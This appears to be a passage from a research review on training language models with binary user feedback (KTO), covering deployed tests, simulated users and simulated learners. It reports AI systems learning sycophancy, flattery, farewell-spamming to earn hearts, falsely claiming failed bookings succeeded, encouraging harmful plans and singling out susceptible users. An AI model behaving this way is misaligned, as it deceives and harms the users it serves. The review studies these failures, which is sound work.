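Han and colleagues labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a 0 usually means that the user did not react, not that they disliked the message. They trained a classifier with 8 billion parameters on a million of these examples, after raising the share of hearts to 10%. The classifier scores a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 prompts also had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. None of those versions had been trained directly on the score.

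Meta next used the score as a reward. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best of them, with a KL penalty. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the model, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
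|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version (95% confidence interval from under 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the aggressive version (19% to 37%). The real uncertainty is larger, because both intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, although one user may send many.

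The answers became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because users tend to react when they leave. The aggressive version sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. KTO with balanced weights could learn the same farewell habit from these labels, since messages that receive hearts at twice the average rate are above its approval threshold.

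The classifier also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style.

The lack of pairs seems to have been a smaller problem. In a test on Anthropic's helpfulness data, they randomly kept one answer from each ranked pair and trained a reward model on the resulting labels. It predicted preferences about 3% less accurately than a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. But these labels came from paid raters who had compared two answers, so the test didn't include the silences and farewells found in the real log.

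### Clicks on suggested questions

In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used KTO itself to train a deployed model on user clicks. The model serves Xiaobu, a phone assistant that has over 150 million monthly users and is made by the Chinese manufacturer OPPO. After the assistant answers a question, it suggests further requests that the user can tap. Some of them start a function on the phone, such as freeing up storage.

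The language model writes several suggestions at once. If the user clicks any of them, the whole set gets a good label. Otherwise it gets a bad one. Because users rarely see two sets for the same conversation, the researchers considered ranked pairs impractical and left DPO out of the comparison.

A missing click says little about the suggestions if the user hardly ever clicks. Luo and colleagues therefore give each example its own weight, in place of KTO's two fixed weights:

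- **User activity.** For users who rarely click, a click counts up to 25% more and a missing click up to 25% less. The initial formula does the reverse for active users.
- **Phone functions.** A clicked set that can start a phone function counts up to 2.25 times as much, depending on how often people use that function. An unclicked one counts for nothing.

The final weight is the larger of the two weights for a clicked set and the smaller for an unclicked one. For ordinary suggestions, this cancels the adjustment for active users and leaves their labels at a weight of 1. For suggestions that start a phone function, it sets the approval threshold to zero, so a click can raise their probability but a lack of clicks cannot directly lower it. The loss therefore reflects the developers' view of what users want as well as the users' behaviour.

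The live test ran from 21 to 27 April 2026, and each model received 5% of traffic. All the models started from Qwen3 14B. The researchers used $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the value that KTO's designers recommend. An AI judge rated the relevance of 1,000 samples per model.

| Model | Clicks | Click-through rate | Relevant | Rate, users who click often | Rate, users who click rarely |
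|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,063,499 | 30.95% | 97.1% | 83.30% | 9.39% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,069,529 | 30.98% | 95.9% | 83.20% | 9.38% |
| Plain KTO | 1,100,807 | 31.67% | 95.6% | 84.17% | 9.04% |
| Weighted KTO | 1,113,871 | 31.98% | 95.7% | 83.58% | 9.45% |

Weighted KTO raised clicks by 4.7% and the click-through rate by 3.3%, and plain KTO accounts for about 70% of the gain in the rate. It is uncertain how much the weights add, since weighted KTO's click-through rate was 1% higher than plain KTO's in this test but nearly 6% higher in another test the following week, where each model received 2% of traffic. Luo and colleagues give no error ranges for either result.

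The last two columns show how an uneven supply of labels can affect frequent and infrequent clickers. With the starting model, frequent clickers supplied about 94% of the two groups' clicks. Plain KTO raised the click-through rate for frequent clickers but lowered it for infrequent clickers, probably because most of the good labels reflected frequent clickers' tastes. With the weights, the rate for infrequent clickers recovered to slightly above its starting level.

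### Labels inferred from the next message

A user who writes "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" shows that the first plot was missing something, without pressing a feedback button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who used GPT models for free in return for sharing their conversations, and LMSYS from visitors to a site for comparing chatbots.

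Researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards. This is far more feedback than users give through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it is mostly negative. Users rephrased the request, pointed out an error or asked for something missing, and rarely gave praise.

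The praise can also be misleading. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS they were also of the lowest quality, and many came from users who were trying to get around a model's safety training and encouraged it when it complied. Treating that praise as a good label would teach the model to comply again. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of the highest quality, so praise can mean different things in different products.

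Next messages are also hard to label automatically. In full conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. People do better, but not reliably. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored 0.70 when judging whether a message contained feedback. Annotators who judged the quality of interactions for OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use scored only 0.13, according to Thoughtful Technologist's commentary *How People Use ChatGPT*. *UPSHIFT* (2026) points out that even a correctly read message can be uncertain evidence, because a follow-up may only advance the task and the user's goals may have changed.

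Training on this feedback has had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that training a model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones can make it worse. They then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, given the user's complaint, and trained on the rewrites. This helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. On LMSYS, a reward model given the complaint scored the rewrite above a fresh answer from the same strong model only 48% of the time.

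*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method, which combines users' follow-up messages with their longer conversation history, beat strong baselines when the researchers evaluated answers for individual users. But the training data was a fixed collection, so the experiments did not show what happens when a deployed model keeps learning from reactions to its own answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes that other groups have few open datasets on which to repeat such work.

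### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

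In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In its post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, and that the GPT‑4o update had added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the sycophancy worse.

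Besides the thumbs signal, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI still called the thumbs signal "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

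The post-mortem doesn't compare the model with one trained without the thumbs signal, and it omits the signal's weight and the loss used to turn thumbs into a reward. The case is therefore weak evidence about any particular method, including KTO. Meta's test isolates the effect of user feedback better because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It released the update because a trial with a small number of users looked good. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that learned to flatter from these ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. OpenAI later said that releasing the update was the wrong decision.

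### What a thumbs-up measures

A thumbs-up records that a user was satisfied at the moment of rating. Users can often judge an answer's tone and relevance, and whether it did what they asked. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may be unable to judge its accuracy, and they have not yet seen its consequences. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it, so someone who discovered a mistake a week later could not withdraw a thumbs-up.

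User feedback can still help with accuracy when people notice errors. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI used ChatGPT feedback on false answers, along with other labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

When errors are harder to notice, ordinary readers can miss them in their ratings. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) compared experts' and lay participants' ratings of chatbot advice about abuse through phones and other technology. The lay participants rated their confidence in each answer and how hard it would be to follow. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered imperfect. The participants also agreed little with one another, and this noise may have hidden a real difference.

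Experts are not a perfect standard either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies to people seeking emotional support on three qualities. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.80 on how much a reply soothed to 0.40 on how much it endorsed.

Evidence on later benefit is mostly indirect. Han and colleagues found that a user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher when the share of first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, and 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up. People who already like a chatbot may react more and return more, so this does not show that earning more hearts brings users back. Returning is also a poor measure of benefit, since people may return to an assistant that flatters them.

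*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closest to comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with harm. The researchers used an AI classifier on over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to find replies that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or dictating a message to a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions had a higher share of thumbs up than the overall average.

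The pattern changed when the transcript showed that the harm had already happened. Users who had adopted or acted on a false belief still gave an above-average share of thumbs up, and in a separate sample most such users went on believing it. Users who had acted against their own values or judgement gave a share well below average, probably because many of them expressed regret. Users seem to penalise the harm they recognise, so a simulator could match their ratings exactly and still reward a model for misleading people.

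Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The higher ratings also do not necessarily carry over to a trained reward model. The researchers had a model write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite this kind of harm. Choosing the reply that a standard reward model scored highest did not change the rate of harmful replies much. That reward model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, not only those that users liked.

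## Labels from language models that stand in for users

Unlike real users, a language model that plays a user can rate every answer, and it lets researchers study harmful behaviour without exposing anyone to it. Simulated ratings have been fairly reliable for ranking training methods and finished models. They are a poor substitute for any particular person's ratings, and training a model on them may not make it serve real people better.

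### Ways to simulate a label

The simplest simulated rater is a prompted judge. A developer gives a language model a prompt, one or two answers and some criteria, and asks it for a verdict. Such judges can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), human raters agreed with one another on 69% of comparisons between summaries and with ChatGPT on 63%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 70% among human raters and 72% with ChatGPT.

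A developer can get binary labels by asking the judge for scores and dividing them into good and bad. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* because models were very bad at following an instruction to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally. Their simulated users rated each reply from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations became good examples and the bottom sixteenth became bad ones. The two groups are always the same size, and the cutoffs rise as the model improves, so a rating of 7 could lead to a good label in the first round and a bad one later.

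Labels made by applying a cutoff to scores can differ from labels made by comparing answers. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected separate ratings of two answers and a direct ranking of the pair, and the ratings and rankings conflicted in about 60% of cases, both for GPT-3.5-Turbo and for people. Ties may account for many of the conflicts, since people called the answers equal 31% of the time when ranking and 41% when rating.

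A persona tells the model what kind of user to rate as. It can be a single line telling the model to act impatient, or a full profile taken from a survey. The model can also write the user's side of a whole conversation and rate it at the end, or after every turn, as in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026). *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey paper, orders these simulated users from cooperative customers with a clear task to vague, emotional ones with lasting personas. The rewards also become more elaborate in that order, from a simple signal of task success to dedicated reward models.

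### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made the first direct test of whether training methods rank the same under simulated and human feedback. They had a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and collected preferences from both crowdworkers and simulated annotators. They then trained models on each set of preferences. Humans compared the answers of the models trained on human preferences with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, and simulated annotators did the same for the models trained on simulated preferences.

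The 13 simulated annotators were different prompts for GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003. Two of the prompts asked for a preference for long or short answers. For training, the researchers also replaced half the labels with coin tosses, which flips a quarter of all labels on average. Without this noise, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The pool chose the longer answer about as often as people did, in 64% of pairs compared with 62%.

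| Method | Win rate, simulated training and judging | Win rate, human training and judging |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
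| Quark | 35.6% | not tested |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 32.4% | not tested |

"Best of 1,024" samples 1,024 answers from the language model and picks the one that a reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. Expert iteration fine-tunes the language model on answers picked this way, and Quark repeatedly trains it on the highest-scoring group of its own answers.

The rank correlation between the two columns was 0.98, where 1 means identical orders, but this includes systems such as GPT-4 that the researchers had not trained. Among the six models with both scores in the table, it was 0.94, because the two models fine-tuned on examples swapped places. The other four, the only ones of the six that learned from preferences, came out in the same order both times, which has a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance. This is encouraging, but four methods is a small sample.

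The test also provides little evidence about the losses in this reference. It predates KTO, and it included DPO and conditional fine-tuning only in simulation. Conditional fine-tuning, the method closest to training on binary labels, made the starting model worse. The test left open whether KTO and DPO would rank the same way under human and simulated labels.

#### Why the noise mattered

With human preferences, raising a model's reward-model score further improved its win rate up to a point and then lowered it. This is over-optimisation, in which the model exploits errors in the reward model. It also occurred with labels from the noisy pool, but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, although that prompt agreed with people about as often as the pool did. A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have concluded that best-of-1,024 sampling was much better than PPO, contrary to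 the results with human preferences.

The difference lay in consistency. A single human annotation differed from the majority of others 35% of the time, a label from the noisy pool 43% and a label from the GPT-4 prompt 10%. Further tests showed that randomly flipping labels, more than using a variety of annotators, caused the over-optimisation. The smallest share of flipped labels that produced it, among those Dubois and colleagues tried, was 25%.

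Similar noise would affect KTO in a way that follows from the approval threshold. If a quarter of binary labels flip at random, an answer with approval rate $q$ has an approval rate in the data of

$$q' = 0.25 + 0.5\,q$$

The flips leave an approval rate of 50% unchanged, so with equal weights on good and bad labels, KTO still pushes every answer in the same direction, but half as hard on average. Unequal weights can change the direction. If they set the threshold at 69%, an answer needs a true approval rate of 88% to pass it after the flips. Weights that balance the noisy labels avoid this problem, because the flips shift the overall share of good labels in the same way as they shift each answer's approval rate.

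#### What did not carry over

The best settings differed between the two kinds of feedback. The best KL penalty for PPO was 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the reward models produced scores on different scales. A developer who tunes a method in simulation therefore has to tune it again on human data.

Models trained on simulated labels also did worse with human judges than a model trained on human preferences. When crowdworkers compared each model with Davinci003, the PPO model trained on human preferences won 55% of comparisons. The PPO model trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on labels from the noisy pool of annotators won 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%. The more consistent single prompt was therefore better for training a model for people to use, although the noisy pool was better for choosing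 a method.

### Later comparisons with real users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this comparison in *PRISM-X*, with newer models and a much broader group of people. They invited back 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which: the ordinary model, one prompted with information about the participant, one trained with DPO on everyone's earlier preferences, and one trained with a form of DPO that also learned individual preferences. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment.

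The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking, in which both fine-tuned models beat the other two. This supports the AlpacaFarm result for judging finished models, though all the preferences used for training came from people. But GPT-4o predicted individual participants' choices far less well than their own consistency would allow. Compared with real people, it also raised different topics, varied much less, and was more influenced by an answer's position on the screen.

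Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail customer service tasks, with the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and seldom complained.

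People and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task, but its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale, and its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher by 55%. A fixed cut-off on the overall score would therefore produce too many good labels. Balancing KTO's weights may not correct this, because simulation errors can vary with the task. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderate ones.

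An automatic check is not a safe alternative source of labels. The benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used scores a conversation 1 if the company's database ends up in the expected state and 0 otherwise. The human customers considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that scored 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that scored 1. Known faults in the benchmark may explain some of the mismatch.

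#### Simulated users in training

The most relevant evidence comes from training assistants with different simulated users and then testing them on people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter assistant on conversations with a simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. In both cases, two other language models scored the conversation with access to the user's goal, which the assistant could not see.

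In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model beat the untrained assistant 51% of the time, which is no measurable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 58% of the time. Both used the same scoring method, so the gain came from what the simulated users wrote. Developers who check only the quality of simulated labels can miss unrealistic conversations, which train the assistant to handle unrealistic users.

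On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations and judged by other language models, the assistant trained with the plainest role-playing simulator won 55% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. Adding personas raised the win rate slightly, to 61%, and using the fine-tuned simulator instead raised it to 68%. A larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, but a fine-tuned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75%. The fine-tuned simulator helped most in creative writing and hardly at all in mathematics and programming, where success depends less on how the user behaves.

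These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose four specialised simulators resembled people less than the best general models did. Suh and colleagues followed the example of one of the four, UserLM, when they built their fine-tuned simulator. The results probably differ because the tasks did. A simulated airline customer has to follow detailed instructions, which the specialised models did badly, and some introduced themselves as the customer service agent. Open conversation requires less instruction-following, and no simulator has yet proved best for both tasks.

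Newer simulators may narrow the gap. *MIMESIS* (2026) is a simulator trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained against it outperformed agents trained against GPT-5.5 when both were tested with nine simulated users that were not used to train either group. Those nine were also language models, so this is weaker evidence than a test on people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) still found a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing, and took a first step towards closing it by combining simulators with different strengths.

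### KTO on the ratings of simulated users

Williams and colleagues used KTO to study what happens when users reward harmful answers. In each round of training, the latest model had new conversations with simulated users. The researchers turned the users' ratings into good and bad labels as described above, then trained the model with KTO for one pass through those labels. The model was Llama-3 8B Instruct, which also simulated most of the users. GPT-4o-mini simulated the rest.

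| Setting | What raised the ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Support for the plan | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the booking tool always fails, but the user cannot see this | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user goes ahead, enjoys it and rates later replies higher | To leave out the risks and nudge the user to try it |
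| Politics: a user asks a loaded question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The feedback caused it more than the loss did, since an earlier version of the experiment fine-tuned the model on the best-rated conversations instead of using KTO and gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

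#### When only a few users are susceptible

The researchers made most users in the therapy conversations reward good advice, because it is unrealistic to assume that all of them would reward bad advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the model learned to encourage harmful plans with those users and behave properly with the others. It could tell them apart because its prompt included a short description of each user, which mentioned traits such as being gullible or independent.

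The approval threshold helps explain why the other 98% of users offered so little protection. If the model could not tell users apart, about 2% of them would approve of encouragement, and KTO would make it less probable. But a description in the prompt lets the model treat susceptible users separately. Among them, encouragement has an approval rate close to 100%, and other users' disapproval does not lower that rate.

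Removing the word "gullible" did not stop the model from targeting one group of users. When the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. In another test, half the users were susceptible, but both groups had identical descriptions and opening messages, so the model had to infer a user's type from the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

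The labelling method may have contributed. Each simulated user took part in one conversation, and the cutoff between good and bad labels compared ratings across users, so a mediocre reply to a generous user could be labelled good while a decent reply to a strict user was labelled bad. Comparing several replies to the same user would remove that effect, but would not help if the user prefers the harmful reply.

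#### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even at 75% of the examples, this data did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to notice. Those tests were already a weak safeguard, because models trained on susceptible users often scored about the same as the starting model, and scored no differently when 2% of users were susceptible.

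They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried filtering with a plain instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the removed conversations as bad examples for KTO. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but began steering users away from making them, and the filter often missed this. In the therapy setting, the filter flagged most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned to give them from the borderline cases that remained.

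#### What the experiment assumes

The experiment shows what KTO can do when some users reward harm, but it cannot show how many such users exist, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users susceptible. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for a harmful choice to reliably lead to a pleasant experience. They argue that this matters little if even a small minority of real users resembles the simulated ones.

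The GPT-4o update and the thumbs-up ratings for risky Claude conversations support a milder version of the concern. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on real people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to form a relationship with the user, and people rated these models higher. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead paid annotators about facts and code. None of these studies tested whether a model learns to single out a vulnerable minority of real users.

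Real feedback is also much sparser. In the simulation every conversation got a rating, so the most extreme reactions always reached the training data. If 2% of a product's users were susceptible and 1% of conversations got a rating, a million conversations would include about 200 rated ones from susceptible users. That could be enough for a model to learn to target them, or too few to stand out from the other ratings. Susceptible users might rate more often, which would make targeting easier.

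### Do language models have loss aversion?

KTO borrows from a theory of human choice. To test whether simulated raters share the traits that theory describes, researchers have given language models gambles like those Tversky and Kahneman used.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted several theories of choice to nine models. Versions of prospect theory fitted best for eight of them, but loss aversion was weak and inconsistent. The loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with a human average of 1.955 in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis. In closer tests of two models, $\lambda$ ranged from 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5 and from 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5-nano.

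If we ignore the curvature of the value function, a person with the average human coefficient would accept an even chance of losing \$100 or winning a prize only if the prize were at least \$196. The minimum prize would be between \$107 and \$128 for Kimi K2.5 and at most \$104 for GPT-5-nano. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a similar lack of loss aversion in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, with a coefficient of about 1 under neutral conditions.

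*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models on a range of scenarios and on a purely mathematical version of the same decision. It concludes that how much risk a model takes also depends on how the prompt describes the situation and the options, and suggests that models acquired human biases along with human language. If the prompt has this effect, a model's coefficient describes its behaviour under one kind of prompt, and a persona or a new setting could change the coefficient.

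A model may also repeat what it has read about people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) addresses this by telling models how most participants in an experiment had supposedly chosen. In one condition, the reported majority was loss-averse and turned down an even chance of losing \$5 or winning \$6. In the other, it accepted the same gamble. Comparing the conditions separates a model's own tendency from the effect of the reported majority.

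#### Whether the training loss needs it

KTO does not need loss-averse raters. It did well on UltraFeedback's labels, which came from a language model whose loss aversion was unknown. To see why, suppose a rater approves an answer with probability $\sigma(v(z))$, where $z$ is the answer's signed distance from the rater's reference point and $v$ is Tversky and Kahneman's value function without the curvature. An answer one unit below the reference point has an approval rate of 27% with loss aversion of $\lambda = 1$ and 12% with $\lambda = 2$. Both rates are below 50%, so KTO with equal weights makes the answer less probable either way. Loss aversion never moves an answer across the reference point. It matters more for BCO, whose log loss fits the approval rate itself. With $\beta = 0.1$, BCO would settle 10 nats below its reference level when $\lambda = 1$ and 20 nats below when $\lambda =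 2$.

The result changes if the rater weighs an answer's merits and faults separately. Suppose a correct but condescending answer gains 3 for correctness and loses 2 for tone. Without loss aversion, the total is +1 and the approval rate is 73%. With $\lambda = 2$, the total is −1 and the approval rate is 27%, so KTO would push the answer in the opposite direction. If real readers are loss-averse about text in this way, a simulated rater without loss aversion would approve too many useful but flawed answers. Experiments with money cannot settle whether a simulated rater is loss-averse about text, because a model's choices between gambles need not resemble its ratings of answers.

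## Training tutors on the responses of simulated learners

The simulated users in the last section judged answers. A simulated learner, a model playing a student, can also attempt a problem before and after an explanation, so a developer can see whether the explanation helped. This matters because teaching aims at what students can do later without help, and a student can enjoy a lesson but learn little from it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) cites a conversational tutor, Ruffle&Riley, that engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term learning advantage.

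Labels that reward helpful answers can train a bad tutor, because a correct answer can be poor teaching. A model trained to be correct usually gives the full solution, while a good tutor often withholds it and asks a guiding question.

Few researchers measure whether people learn from language-model tutors. Adak and colleagues coded about 88 studies of tutoring with language models. In 77, researchers assessed the quality of the teaching, and in 15 they trained a model specifically to tutor. Only 10 measured what people learned, and only one of those tested delayed retention or transfer to new material. Many of the other studies had a narrower aim, such as building a better simulator, so leaving out a measure of learning was not always a failing.

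### Four signals and how to label them

A simulated learner can supply at least four kinds of signal, and a developer can turn each of them into either format.

| Signal | As a ranked pair | As a binary label |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer | Prefer the hint more likely to lead to a correct answer | Good if the next answer is correct |
| Revision | Prefer the comments that led to the better essay | Good if the essay improved by a set margin |
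| Rating | Prefer the explanation with the higher rating | Good if the rating is above a cut-off |
| Later test | Prefer the lesson with the larger gain | Good if the test score rose |

The learner's next answer is the quickest signal to collect and the easiest to inflate, because a tutor can state the solution or ask something trivial. Learners' ratings have the same weakness as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a learner may like being told the answer. A later test is closest to the aim of teaching, but it comes after many turns, and it is hard to tell which of them helped. If the test repeats the problem from the lesson, it can also reward a tutor for giving the answer. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors on learning gains, concludes that how learning is measured determines whether such a reward favours teaching over giving the answer.

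KTO's approval threshold creates a further problem for binary labels. Suppose a simulated learner solves an easy problem 85% of the time without help and 90% after a hint, and a hard problem 10% of the time without help and 40% after a hint. If a hint is labeled good whenever the learner then answers correctly, its approval rate is the success rate after the hint. KTO with equal weights would make the first hint more probable and the second less probable, although the second raised the success rate six times as much. Ranked pairs or BCO's matching would largely avoid this. A developer using KTO could instead label a hint good when it clearly raises the success rate.

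Simulation also weakens the main argument for binary labels, which is that pairs are scarce. A real student who has understood one explanation cannot try a second from the same starting point, but a developer can reset a simulated learner and test both. Pairs are then almost as easy to collect as single labels, which may be why most of the work below uses DPO. Binary labels would still be useful for combining simulated data with classroom records, where each student saw only one explanation.

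### KTO on synthetic tutoring dialogues

*Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) compared KTO with DPO and with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), another loss for ranked pairs. IPO penalises the squared difference between the gap in implied reward and a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, so widening the gap past the target increases the loss.

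The data consisted of biology lessons in which GPT-4 played both student and tutor. With each reply, the tutor filled in three fields: an assessment of the student's last answer, a teaching action such as giving a hint or supplying the solution, and the state of the current subproblem. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on 600 of these conversations, then compared its replies with GPT-4's in another 600. When any field differed, they labeled GPT-4's reply as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected.

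The labels therefore record agreement with GPT-4's choices as a tutor. Every conversation included a simulated student, but whether that student later understood anything did not affect the labels.

The table gives the percentage of fields that each trained model filled in correctly in held-out GPT-4 conversations. The last two columns use the best $\beta$ for each loss.

| Model | Fine-tuning only | DPO | IPO | KTO | DPO, best $\beta$ | KTO, best $\beta$ |
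|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 77 | 74 | 75 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 74 | 71 | 72 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | 23 | 73 | 72 | 75 | 73.4 | 75.7 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO led on two of the three models. After tuning, KTO led on all three, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. On F1, which combines precision and recall, the tuned methods tied on two models and DPO led by 0.01 on the third, so KTO's advantage is slight. The settings were also unusual. The learning rate was $10^{-7}$, a fiftieth of what KTO's designers recommend for models of this size, and KTO's best $\beta$ was 0.9, above their recommended range.

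Sonkar and colleagues also measured the perplexity of hints and of replies that gave the solution away. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. For the original Mistral model, the two were almost equal, at 2.11 for hints and 2.06 for solutions. Fine-tuning changed them to 2.06 and 5.51, and KTO then lowered them to 1.90 and 5.01. Nearly all of Mistral's shift away from giving solutions therefore came from fine-tuning it to imitate GPT-4, before any preference training. With Zephyr, KTO added to the shift, raising the perplexity of solutions from 13.9 to 16.8.

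The experiments show that KTO can train tutors on machine-made tutoring labels about as well as DPO can. No students used these tutors, and the experiments did not measure learning.

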